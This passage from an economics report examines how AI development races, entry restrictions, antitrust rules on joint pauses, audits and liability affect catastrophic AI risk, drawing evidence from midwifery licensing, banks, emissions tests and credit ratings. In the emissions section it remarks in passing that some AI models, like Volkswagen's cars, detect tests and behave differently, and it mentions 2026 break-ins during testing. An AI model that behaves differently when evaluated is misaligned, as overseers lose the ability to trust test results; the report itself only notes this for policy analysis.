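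A firm that speeds up improves its chance of winning and also brings AGI forward for everyone. The earlier arrival is another reason to hurry if AGI's expected value to the firms is positive, and a reason to hold back if it is negative. Extra resources weaken either reason because AGI would then arrive soon anyway. Working 10% faster saves almost a year if AGI is ten years away, but only about a month if it is one year away.

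With few firms, extra resources therefore weaken a reason to hurry, so firms spend a larger share on safety and the risk falls. The risk rises when there are many firms, because extra resources then weaken a reason to hold back. At the critical number of firms, they are indifferent to when AGI arrives, and extra resources don't change the risk.

In this simplified race, a cap on each developer's computing power would increase the risk of disaster in a market with few developers and reduce it in one with many. These effects could differ if safety depended on the total amount a firm spent on it rather than the share of the firm's resources. A regulator should not assume that limiting computing power has the same effect as limiting the number of developers.

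### Why more developers may be more careful

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same researchers, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, each player decides how tightly to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions make that player's version stronger in the contest that follows, but increase the chance of a catastrophe that destroys everyone. The loosest restrictions that any player chooses determine that chance.

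All players end up equally reckless, because a player that is more careful than its most reckless rival can relax its restrictions and improve its chance of winning without adding any risk. How reckless they are depends only on the player that values winning most. If everyone else has abandoned all restraint, the last player gains nothing by keeping any, so complete recklessness is always a possible outcome. Polborn focuses on the safest outcome that can last.

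In one of his examples, winning is worth only a tenth as much to a player as avoiding catastrophe. His formula for the chance of a catastrophe with *N* players is

1 / [1 + (N²/(N − 1)) × (1 + π/N)/(απ)],

where π is 0.1 and α measures how decisive a small advantage is. When α is 30, a player that is 1% stronger than its only rival has about a 57% chance of winning. When α is 3, it has just under 51%. The table assumes that dropping all restrictions would be riskier than any of these outcomes.

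| Developers | Chance of catastrophe if a small advantage matters a lot (α = 30) | If it matters less (α = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 42% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 39% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 32% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 21% | 2.6% |

A single developer has nobody to beat, so it takes no risk. The outcome is least safe with two developers and becomes safer with each additional one. With ten developers, a small improvement is less likely to beat all the others, but a catastrophe is just as fatal to the developer that causes it. Polborn proves this assuming that no developer values winning more than avoiding catastrophe.

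### The assumption that reverses the result

The main difference is probably how much of the added risk each developer takes into account. When *N* equal developers compete, making one slightly stronger or faster raises its chance of winning in proportion to (N − 1)/N². This factor is 0.25 with two developers and 0.16 with five, so the benefit of taking more risk falls as the number of developers grows.

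In Polborn's model, the developer that goes furthest determines the risk for everyone, so it takes the whole increase in risk into account no matter how many rivals it has. The temptation to take more risk therefore falls from 0.25 to 0.16.

Now suppose that only the first developer to arrive can cause a catastrophe, as in the 2016 model of Armstrong and colleagues. A developer's own carelessness then matters only if it wins, which happens half the time with two developers and a fifth of the time with five. Dividing the benefit by this chance gives 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 with two developers and 0.16/0.2 = 0.8 with five, so the temptation rises. Since Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also model a race to be first, this could explain why more firms make their race more dangerous. (The comparison ignores the fact that a developer has a smaller expected prize to lose when it has more rivals.)

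Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, varies this assumption within a single model. Laboratories choose how much computing power to spend on making AI more capable during a "takeoff" period. This period begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main case, each of *N* laboratories contributes 1/*N* of the total danger, so each laboratory takes less of the danger into account when there are more laboratories.

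| Racing laboratories | Share of computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

If each laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the incentive to race in his example is greatest with three laboratories and falls as more join. The total risk still rises as laboratories join in every case he calculates, because each adds its own danger. Restricting entry could therefore reduce the total risk even if it made the remaining laboratories less careful.

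Gan chose his inputs to illustrate the model rather than to estimate real risks. The 75%, for example, comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The direction of these results is therefore more useful than their size, and even the direction depends on whether a new developer adds a separate danger or duplicates an existing one.

### What a race implies for limiting entry

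An exclusive licence would end the race in the first example, because a single developer would test its system before deploying it. Expected welfare would rise from $204 million to $240 million. It would be $264 million if two developers both tested before deploying, since one might have a safe system when the other did not. Requiring both developers to complete the test would therefore be better than excluding one.

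This comparison favours the exclusive licence because, in the main model of Choi and colleagues, a second developer does not lower prices. If competition lowered prices enough to add more than $36 million to welfare, even the race would be better than the exclusive licence. The gain from reducing output, covered in the previous section, would apply only to harm that grows with sales.

The value of a second developer also depends on how similar the systems are. In the later example, where both systems have the same flaws, a single developer would create $195 million of welfare, compared with $157 million if two developers both wait and $180 million if both deploy immediately. The second developer adds no new chance of a safe system, but its test gives an unsafe system another chance to pass. An analyst should therefore find out whether newcomers would build their own technology or adapt the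 same models as everyone else.

Reducing the number of developers without eliminating the race is riskier. Under Polborn's assumptions, a quota that cut the number from five to two would raise the chance of catastrophe from 32% to 42% when small advantages matter a lot. Under Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' assumptions, combining the same resources in fewer firms would reduce the risk. An analyst who cannot tell which assumptions are more realistic should not claim that a quota makes a catastrophe less likely.

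The effect on safety also depends on which developers a restriction keeps out. In Polborn's model, excluding the developer most eager to win makes the others more careful, but excluding a cautious one does not. An auction for a limited number of places could therefore select the wrong developers, because those most eager to win may also bid the most.

An entry fee can have opposite effects on the race, depending on its size. Choi and colleagues' model has no fee, but we can add one that a developer pays when it first deploys. The table uses the first example, with perfect testing.

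| Fee ($m) | Profit from waiting if the rival waits ($m) | Profit from deploying if the rival waits ($m) | Profit from waiting if the rival deploys ($m) | Profit from deploying if the rival deploys ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 45.6 | 22.4 | 34 |
| 10 | 36 | 35.6 | 14.4 | 24 |
| 25 | 24 | 35 | 6 | 9 |

A $10 million fee slightly favours waiting, because a developer that tests first pays only if its system turns out to be safe. Both developers may then wait, although they will still race if each expects the other to. A $25 million fee brings the race back by making it more valuable to be first. A developer that arrives second would earn only $20 million against a safe rival, so it would not pay the fee, and the first developer would keep the whole market.

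A quota would have a similar effect if officials gave places to the first developers to deploy. Announcing a restriction well in advance could also encourage developers to launch before it took effect. A licence standard avoids these problems if every developer must pass the same test before deployment and nobody gains a place by applying early. In the first example, such a rule would raise each developer's profit by $10 million, so developers might support it even if it kept nobody out.

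A restriction on selling may do little for safety if the danger arises during development. The 2026 break-ins, for instance, happened during tests. A developer without permission to sell could still train and test powerful models, and one in another country could continue to race. The danger from a race depends on how many developers are racing, and a restriction on new sellers may hardly change that number if the leading developers are already in the market.

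These models cannot show whether an entry restriction would solve the lemons problem or preserve a developer's reputation rent, because they fix the number of developers rather than allowing free entry, and buyers' uncertainty about safety plays little part in them. In the model of Choi and colleagues, everyone learns after one period whether a deployed system is safe, and before that the developer's profit does not depend on what buyers believe. Gan's model leaves out customers' payments.

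If a restriction improves ordinary safety by protecting reputation but makes a race more dangerous, the analyst has to estimate both effects and add them up. The effect on reputation probably matters more for a company that adapts existing models for clinics, while the race may matter more for one that trains the most advanced models, especially if a catastrophe would leave no customers to punish the company.

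### Slowing down together

One developer's restraint may achieve little. In Gan's main example, if one of three laboratories nearly stops its capability research, the other two only reduce the share of their computing power devoted to such research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three followed the same rule, the chance would fall to 6%, and the takeoff period would last 69 months instead of 18.

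An agreement to slow down could break US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) reports that when competitors agree to restrict output, courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. An agreement to delay new models looks like a restriction on output even if its purpose is safety.

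Felstead applies the law to four ways of pausing development after a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had proposed:

| How developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides independently | Little, because there is no agreement |
| They sign an agreement to pause | Considerable, because courts may treat it as an automatically illegal limit on output |
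| Each promises a shared auditor that it will pause if any developer's model fails | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help their defence |
| A law or regulation requires the pause | None from complying with it |

Antitrust law can discourage an agreement that it doesn't forbid. The Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private parties can all bring cases, and Felstead argues that the prospect of a case may be enough to deter developers from cooperating. Anthropic has asked regulators to clarify what kinds of safety cooperation the law allows.

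Testing each other's models carries less antitrust risk than agreeing to delay them. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models. But such cooperation does not remove the advantage of deploying first. Similarly, Gan points out that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and outside audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and these meetings may themselves raise antitrust concerns.

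Antitrust regulators have good reason to be suspicious of agreements to delay deployment, because developers that can agree to delay a dangerous model can also agree to delay a safe one, or to keep prices high while they wait. An entry restriction would make such collusion easier by leaving fewer developers to coordinate and keeping out newcomers that might undercut them. A public rule that sets the test and the length of the delay gives developers less opportunity to use safety as an excuse for collusion.

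Developers may slow down without an agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can race or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and both firms risk disaster whenever the more advanced firm gets too far ahead of that knowledge. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, permanent racing is not stable, and the firms can keep pace with safety knowledge because each expects the other to do the same. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

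Suppose racing would increase both firms' profits by 10% a year, while keeping pace with safety knowledge would increase them by 4%. If racing brought a constant risk of disaster, both firms would be better off slowing down once that risk exceeded 6% a year, though they might still race if each expected the other to. Unlike in the suicide region, a large shared danger can make these firms more cautious, partly because each can observe the other and respond.

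Fudenberg and Koh find that firms are less able to sustain this restraint when they can hide their progress until deployment, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) also finds that when the risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if its rival does. If the firms cannot observe each other well, each keeps going in the hope that the other will stop first. A legal duty to report internal progress promptly could therefore help developers slow down without an agreement. A regulator could collect and publish the reports so that developers would not have to exchange sensitive information privately and risk a separate antitrust problem.

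## Checking the predictions against other industries

Nobody has measured how entry restrictions affect the safety of AI systems, but analysts can test the theory on other industries where customers struggled to judge quality and where entry rules or the number of rivals changed. They need to know why the change happened. If states had licensed midwives because deaths in childbirth were already falling, for example, analysts who simply compared deaths before and after licensing would credit it with a decline that would have happened anyway.

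### Midwives and deaths in childbirth

In 1877 Illinois became the first American state to regulate midwives, by requiring a licence. In the early twentieth century most women still gave birth at home, with either a doctor or a midwife solely responsible for the delivery. Pregnancy and childbirth killed about 650 women for every 100,000 live births.

Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, study the 22 states that began licensing midwives between 1900 and 1940. For the 18 states with death rates from before and after the law, they compare the changes with those in other states over the same years. They estimate that licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7–8%, or about 45 per 100,000 births. Midwives attended about 40% of births before the First World War. If licensing did not change that share and saved only midwives' patients, it reduced deaths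 among those patients by about 18%.

The researchers checked several other explanations for the fall in maternal deaths. These deaths were not already falling faster in the states that were about to pass a law. Better hygiene in general would also have reduced deaths from tetanus and from infections unrelated to childbirth, but neither fell noticeably after licensing. Other deaths among women of childbearing age did not rise either, as they might have if doctors and midwives had started recording maternal deaths under other causes.

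In eight of the 18 states, an applicant could get a midwifery licence after basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer, and even these laws reduced deaths by about 5%. The estimated reduction was about 13% in the five states that required graduation from a school of midwifery, though the difference could be due to chance. Midwives learned to keep their hands and equipment clean, to avoid intervening, and to call a doctor when they saw signs of trouble. Licensing therefore probably changed midwives' methods as well as who could practise, which fits Shapiro's model of licensing as a minimum amount of training.

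Enforcement seems to have mattered too. Maternal deaths fell by about 9% in cities, where officials reportedly enforced the laws more strictly, and by less than 4% in rural areas, where the fall could be due to chance.

Families could have learned little from a midwife's record. Suppose a careless midwife loses one mother in 100, a careful one loses one in 200, and each attends 50 births a year. The careless midwife has a 61% chance of a year without a death, and the careful one has a 78% chance. A family that initially saw a 50% chance that its midwife was careful would raise that estimate only to 56% after a year without a death.

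Reputation could also mislead families. Middle- and upper-class women increasingly chose doctors because the public thought doctors were more competent. Yet according to Anderson and colleagues, studies at the time found that doctors' patients died at higher rates than trained midwives' patients. Doctors may have seen more of the difficult cases, but they also used forceps too often and carried infections from other patients.

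### Home repairs bought online

*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) studies an online platform for home improvement services, where customers have much more information. Across hundreds of service categories, they can see prices, reviews and whether the platform has verified a professional's licence. Verified licences appeared on the site at different times, so the researchers could test whether customers became more likely to hire a professional once the site showed a verified licence. Customers responded more to reviews than to licences, and a separate consumer survey supported this result. There was also some evidence that customers treat the two as substitutes, which would mean that a licence matters less when a professional already has good reviews.

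An earlier version of *Consumer Protection in an Online World* also compares states. Stricter licensing rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with higher customer satisfaction.

A second study of a large home services marketplace, *Does Occupational Licensing Reduce Value Creation on Digital Platforms?*, measures the loss of supply. The marketplace turns customers' searches into sales leads, which professionals can accept or ignore. Using 21 million observations and two natural experiments, the researchers find that licensing reduces the share of leads that professionals accept by an average of 25%, for example from 40 in every 100 to 30. They estimate that professionals and the platform lose from licensing and that consumers do not gain.

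The licences may still have been useful. Customers may ignore a licence because they assume that everyone on the site meets the legal minimum. Satisfaction ratings also miss hidden faults, since a homeowner might give an electrician five stars for wiring that causes a fire ten years later. And states with strict rules may differ from other states in ways that affect prices and satisfaction.

### Whether buyers' information explains the difference

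A licence should help most where buyers have little other information about quality, so the availability of reviews could explain why licensing saved mothers' lives but apparently did little for homeowners. Evidence that customers treat reviews and licences as substitutes supports this explanation, because it comes from within a single market.

But the two cases also differ because midwifery had no rules before its first licence, whereas the home services research compares stricter rules with looser ones. A first licence may remove the most dangerous sellers, so a stricter one may add little. Research on dentists, which Anderson and colleagues review, supports this second explanation. In a 2000 study, Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle compared US Air Force recruits who had grown up in states with different licensing rules for dentists. Recruits from the strictest states had no better teeth,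 although basic dental work seemed to cost more there. These recruits had grown up without online reviews, so a lack of reviews is not enough to make a stricter licence worthwhile.

Stricter rules sometimes improve quality. Joseph Hotz and Mo Xiao found in 2011 that state child care regulations reduced the number of centres but improved their services.

Results for midwifery differ by period. Using births from 1989 to 2021, Kiser finds that home births rose by 20–30% when states began to license midwives who were not nurses, but finds little evidence that this affected the health of mothers or infants. Licensing here gave mothers more choice. An analyst should therefore check what sellers could legally do before a licence existed, because licensing can open a market as well as restrict it.

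What buyers know probably explains part of the difference between midwives and home repairs, but we cannot tell how much. A cleaner test would compare how one licensing law affects sellers with many reviews and sellers with few, using an outcome, such as fires or injuries, that does not depend on what customers notice.

Customers learn little from experience about safeguards against rare AI failures, so these safeguards are closer to midwifery than to home repairs. The first licence for AI developers would also be introduced when few rules exist, as the first midwifery licences were. But the officials who licensed midwives knew that clean hands prevented infection. AI licensors do not yet have an equally well-tested rule to enforce, so they should expect a smaller benefit until they find one.

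### Bank profits and risk

The theory predicts that restricting entry can make established sellers more careful by giving them more future profit to lose. Banking is a good test because a bank's licence, or charter, can be valuable when few rivals are allowed in. Economists call this the bank's charter value and often measure it as the difference between the bank's market value and its book value, which is its assets minus its debts as recorded in its accounts.

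Suppose a bank's owners are considering a gamble that has an even chance of earning them $20 million or ruining the bank. If it fails, they lose the $5 million they have invested and the bank's charter, while the government pays the depositors. The gamble is worth taking if the charter is worth less than $15 million to them. The owners would decline it if the charter were worth $30 million, but would take it if competition reduced the charter's value to $10 million.

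Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, uses this reasoning to explain why American deposit insurance worked well for most of its first fifty years and ran into major problems in the early 1980s. The government charged banks a fixed rate for insurance however much risk they took, so banks had a reason to take more, but valuable charters had held them back. Keeley tests the idea on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986 and finds that measures of bank risk rose as charter values fell.

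This matches the prediction but is not conclusive. Many other things changed for American banks over those years. Investors also pay less for a bank that has already made bad loans, so risk-taking may have lowered charter values, rather than lower charter values leading to more risk-taking. Later studies of charter value and risk have had mixed results.

*The effects of banking competition on growth and financial stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2022) has a better source of variation. In the late nineteenth century, opening a national bank in a town of more than 6,000 people required twice as much equity (the owners' own money) as in a smaller town. A town of 6,100 people is much like a town of 5,900, so a difference between their banks probably comes from the rule. Simply comparing places with many and few banks would be misleading, according to Liberty Street Economics, a New York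 Federal Reserve blog, because a booming town attracts both banks and borrowers. The number of banks and the amount of lending then rise together even if neither causes the other.

Carlson and colleagues find that banks in towns with lower entry barriers lent more, and the extra credit led to more economic activity. But these banks took more risk and were more likely to default. They operated before federal deposit insurance began in the 1930s, so competition seems to have increased risk even when depositors could lose money if a bank failed.

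A capital requirement acts partly as an entry fee, but it also works like the bond described earlier, because the owners keep the money invested in the bank and lose it if the bank fails. To isolate the effect of competition from new banks, an analyst would compare banks that opened under the same requirement but later faced different barriers to entry.

Some of the extra risk may have been worthwhile. A bank that lends to new businesses will probably fail more often than one that lends only to the safest borrowers, yet its town may be better off. To judge the old rule, we would have to compare the business it cost towns with the damage it prevented, both in dollars. Suppose it cost each of 100 towns $20,000 a year in lost business and prevented two bank failures a year in total. The rule would be worth having only if each failure would have done more than $1 million of damage on average.

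In the earlier bad-news example from the entry-fee model of Atkeson and colleagues, a fee more than doubled useful output because it kept out sellers who did more harm than good. In these towns, however, the higher barrier reduced lending and economic activity. An analyst who expects an AI fee to increase useful output should therefore have evidence that many of the developers it would deter harm their own customers.

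### Emissions tests, where customers want leniency

A car that pollutes harms everyone nearby, but its owner would rather pass an emissions test than pay for repairs. New York licenses private garages to run these tests and fixes the price, so garages can attract customers by being lenient but not by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that customers whose cars fail are 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

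The researchers examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. They compared garages with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, after adjusting for neighbourhood and each car's model, age and mileage. For each extra rival, a garage passed about one more car for every 100 that would otherwise fail.

| Garages or cars | Rise in pass rate for each extra rival (percentage points) |
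|---|---|
| All garages | 0.09 |
| Established garages | 0.07 |
| Garages in their first year | 0.29 |
| Cars built from 1996 to 2000 | 0.25 |
| Cars built in 2001 or later | About zero |
| Luxury cars | About zero |
| Garages that test only their own fleets | No rise |

Garages cluster in busy areas, so something else about those areas could have raised pass rates where garages had more rivals. But that should also have affected garages that test only their own fleets and have no customers to lose, and these garages did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. Rivals also did not raise the pass rate for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

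Bennett and colleagues emphasise that new garages respond most to competition, but a new garage with the average number of nearby rivals, 1.6, is still stricter than an established one. Without nearby rivals, a new garage's pass rate is 0.96 points lower than an established one's. Each rival narrows the gap by 0.22 points, so the new garage becomes more lenient only when it has at least five. A rule that kept out new garages everywhere would therefore exclude many that were stricter than the established ones.

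The design of the test made a larger difference than competition did. Even a garage's first rival, which had the largest effect, raised the pass rate by only about a quarter of a percentage point. A mechanic can erase a car's stored faults, but this also resets several of the self-checks that its computer runs, and the car must be driven before they are complete again. Cars built from 1996 to 2000 can pass with two checks incomplete, while newer cars can have only one. In a laboratory study that Bennett and colleagues cite, lowering the limit from two to one halved the opportunity for fraud. In real inspections, the effect of competition disappeared where the stricter limit applied.

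New York already licensed and inspected garages. In 2010, its officials carried out nearly 7,000 audits, some of them undercover, and revoked 66 garages' licences. The same difficulty would arise with an AI licence if customers wanted developers to weaken a safeguard that protected other people, and if inspectors rarely noticed when developers did so.

Garages are small, but competition may also encourage large firms to cheat. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that compares emissions measured outside the laboratory with carmakers' market shares and the number of similar models on sale. The researchers conclude that fiercer competition leads to more cheating. Volkswagen's cars could detect tests and then behave differently, much as some AI models do. The comparison is useful for AI because a few large companies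 dominate both industries, although car buyers might not have known about the cheating and so might not have been asking for leniency.

### Credit ratings paid for by the borrower

Investors use credit ratings to judge how likely a borrower is to repay, but the borrower usually pays for the rating. An agency therefore has a reason to give generous ratings, just as an outside evaluator might be lenient with an AI developer that chooses and pays it. Moody's and S&P dominated the industry for decades, until a third agency, Fitch, grew large enough to compete with them.

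*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) finds that the two older agencies' ratings rose as Fitch grew. The ratings also became less closely related to the interest that investors demanded on the same bonds, and worse at predicting which borrowers would default. These last two results matter most, because a rise in ratings alone might only mean that borrowers had become safer.

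The decline has at least two possible explanations. Competition may have reduced the agencies' future profits, leaving them less to lose from a damaged reputation, or borrowers may have threatened to take their business to Fitch. The first explanation would support protecting rents, while the second would support changing who pays or chooses the agency.

Fitch's growth may not have caused the decline. If Fitch expanded fastest in industries where borrowers were already receiving generous ratings, those industries would have both more competition and worse ratings, even if Moody's and S&P had ignored their new rival. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) also use Fitch's market share to measure competition, but try to correct for the possibility that the share and the ratings have a common cause. They compare the view that competition inflates ratings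 with the view that agencies will not sacrifice their reputations for a little more business. Because of this dispute, the evidence from ratings deserves less weight than the evidence from nineteenth-century banks, where a population threshold determined the barrier to entry.

The effect may also depend on which rival grows. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examines ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. The researchers think DBRS itself was fairly lenient, and that pressure from regulators reduced agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business. Supervising existing AI evaluators might therefore do more than limiting their number.

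### The findings side by side

| Study | Setting and sample | Source of variation | Main finding | Prediction it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Midwives, 1900–1940; 1,296 state-year observations | States introduced licences at different times | Maternal deaths fell by 7–8% | A standard helps when buyers learn little: supported |
| Farronato and colleagues | Home services on a large online platform | When verified licences appeared on the site | Customers responded more to reviews than to licences | Licences matter less when buyers have other information: partly supported |
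| Keeley | 85 large US bank holding companies, 1970–1986 | Changes in charter value | Risk rose as charter values fell | Rents encourage care: supported, but cause uncertain |
| Carlson and colleagues | US national banks, late nineteenth century | Twice the equity needed to open a bank in towns above 6,000 people | Lower barriers increased credit, economic activity, risk and defaults | Restrictions reduce risk at a cost in output: supported |
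| Bennett and colleagues | 28 million emissions tests in New York, 2007–2010 | Number of rivals within 0.2 miles | Each rival led a garage to pass about one in 100 cars that would otherwise fail | Competition harms strangers when customers want laxity: supported, but the effect is small |
| Becker and Milbourn | Moody's and S&P credit ratings | Growth of Fitch | Ratings rose and became less informative | Competition weakens paid certifiers: disputed |

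### Where AI differs

The largest samples come from industries with many small sellers. With 28 million tests, an analyst can detect a change in about one test result in 1,000, but ten leading AI developers are too few for such precision. With so few developers, a single exit might also change prices, and each developer can watch and respond to its rivals. The bank and garage studies are more relevant to AI than they first appear, because each town or neighbourhood had only a few competitors. But none of these studies involves sellers racing to release a dangerous product first, so they cannot be used to check whether the models of a race are right.

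Rare, large harms make it harder to learn from experience. Thousands of American women died in childbirth each year, enough for researchers to detect a 7% fall. To distinguish the same percentage fall in serious AI accidents from chance, a government would need to see roughly 1,600 accidents with a licence in force and another 1,600 without it. Even with one accident a month, each set would take more than 130 years to collect. A regulator would have to rely on smaller incidents and near misses, which may not have the same causes as a catastrophe.

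AI also changes much faster than midwifery did. In the first two years after a licensing law, maternal deaths were about 6–7% lower than they would otherwise have been, and after five years or more they were about 8–11% lower. The causes of infection stayed the same, so midwives could keep using what they had learned. An AI standard might be outdated before it had a comparable effect. Fast change also makes AI developers' future profits less certain, which weakens the comparison with bank charters.

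The ease of copying AI models affects both the benefits and the drawbacks of restricting entry. If the remaining developers could get enough chips, they could replace lost supply more easily than midwives or banks could, so a restriction might reduce supply less than it did in nineteenth-century banking. But a flaw in a widely copied model can affect every customer at once, whereas a careless midwife endangered only her own patients.

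## Comparing entry restrictions with audits, liability and insurance

Like entry restrictions, audits, liability and insurance cost money, but they can make both established and new developers more careful, and they need not reduce competition. An entry restriction is worth having only if it does better than these alternatives or makes them work better.

### How audits change the case for a fee

An audit can help buyers identify unsafe developers sooner. In the bad-news example from the entry-fee model, buyers took five years on average to do this. The table varies that time and keeps the other assumptions, including logarithmic benefits. It shows output, before counting the cost of audits, as a share of what developers would supply if buyers could see safety investment.

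| Average time before buyers discover an unsafe developer | Smallest fee that makes every entrant safe | Output without a fee | Output with that fee | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 10*C* | 0.5% | 9% | 9 |
| 10 years | 2*C* | 7% | 33% | 26 |
| 5 years | *C* | 19% | 50% | 31 |
| 2.5 years | 0.5*C* | 37% | 67% | 30 |
| 1 year | 0.2*C* | 64% | 83% | 20 |

As Atkeson and colleagues expected, a fee adds the most output when the quality of buyers' information is middling. The welfare gain may instead be largest when information is worst, because that is where a fee increases output by the largest proportion, and with logarithmic benefits each doubling of output is worth the same.

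Audits can also raise output more than a fee does. If discovery takes ten years, the fee raises output from 7% to 33%. An audit that cut discovery time to one year would raise output to 64% without a fee.

Audits can replace a quota too. In the earlier Cournot example, slightly better detection kept six developers careful without a quota. The quota would have cost $3.3 million a year, so audits that achieved the same result would be cheaper if they cost less than $550,000 a year per developer.

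To protect strangers, whose safety customers may not pay for, an audit needs a legal penalty behind it.

### Audit laws and promises in 2026

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers above the computing and revenue thresholds that California and New York also use. From January 2028, each developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's payment to the result.

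The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, and assesses its internal controls. But each developer writes its own framework, so one with a lenient framework could pass the audit without being safe. The audit also does not cover smaller developers, and buyers may find the safety of these developers hardest to judge.

Buyers will see only part of the report, because the developer must publish a summary and a copy but may black out trade secrets and security details. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to the full report. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), they are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for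 later ones, and only the state attorney general can enforce the law. A developer that saved $20 million by cutting safety work would still be $17 million better off after a single $3 million penalty.

California has instead regulated the auditors, through two laws that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, 2026). From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law must register with the state. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign staff who, within the past year, were responsible at the developer for the subject of the audit. The state can also designate auditors as independent verification organisations, a voluntary status that requires demonstrated expertise.

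These two laws do not require developers to undergo an audit, but having one can reduce a developer's legal liability. A separate law requires child-safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). Nine days after signing the auditor laws, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of their deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raises the possibility of placing verification organisations inside leading AI companies.

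In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer. OpenAI's chief executive pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. Such evaluators could notice failures during testing, like the 2026 break-ins, that a yearly audit might find months later. But a company can withdraw a voluntary promise. The White House Accord has the same weakness, because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

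### Why an auditor may please its client

An auditor that reports a client as unsafe may lose that client's business. Suppose each client is worth $10 million in future profits, and an auditor that passes an unsafe developer loses all its clients if this is discovered. An auditor with two clients risks $20 million to keep $10 million, so it will be honest only if the chance of discovery is above 50%. With ten clients, a chance above 10% is enough.

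There are few large AI developers, so if there were many auditors, each would have only a handful of clients. This is a reason to limit the number of auditors, not the number of developers. The growth of a third credit rating agency may have made ratings less accurate, but that evidence is disputed. Illinois's independence requirements may already limit the number of auditors. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety and AI researchers often lack auditing experience.

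A simpler remedy is for a regulator to assign the auditor, so that the auditor does not lose the client by reporting honestly. Illinois's ban on tying auditors' pay to the audit's result does not remove this risk, because a disappointed developer can still hire another auditor the next year.

### How competition changes the right amount of liability

Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it occurs. It can protect people who are not the developer's customers, which reputation often cannot, and it costs a careful developer less than a careless one. But the right amount of liability depends on how many rivals the developer has.

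*Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability* (Chen and Hua, 2017) models firms whose products differ and whose customers can also prevent accidents. Customers may be careless if they are fully compensated for harm. For example, a company might give an AI agent access to files the agent does not need if the developer would pay for any damage. Partial liability reduces this carelessness, and the firm's concern for its reputation can provide the rest of its incentive to invest in safety.

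If products become more alike, prices fall and a good reputation is worth less, so the best level of liability rises. Adding firms also makes a good reputation worth less, but it can reduce what a firm saves by cutting safety, as Chen and Hua (2015) explain in a working paper. The best level of liability can therefore rise and then fall as firms enter.

The Cournot example shows how this can happen. Suppose again that cutting safety saves each of five developers $20 million, and that the saving falls in proportion if a developer sells less. If the interest rate and the chance of discovery are both 10%, a developer that cuts safety expects to lose future profits worth one year's profit. If that loss is smaller than the saving, liability has to make up the difference.

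| Developers | Saving from cutting safety ($m) | Expected loss of future profits ($m) | Expected liability needed ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 25 | 0 |
| 7 | 15 | 14.1 | 0.9 |
| 14 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 29 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Reducing the number of developers from 29 to 14 would increase the need for liability to protect customers, but reducing it further to 5 would remove that need. A government that restricts entry should therefore review its liability rules at the same time.

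### Developers that cannot pay

A developer cannot pay more in damages than the company is worth. Suppose that if it spends *x* million dollars a year on safety, the chance of an accident costing $10 billion is 4%/*x*. The expected harm is then 400/*x* million dollars, and the total of safety spending and expected harm is lowest when the developer spends $20 million. If the developer is worth only $2.5 billion, it will act as if the accident cost that much, so it will spend $10 million and the chance of an accident will be twice as high.

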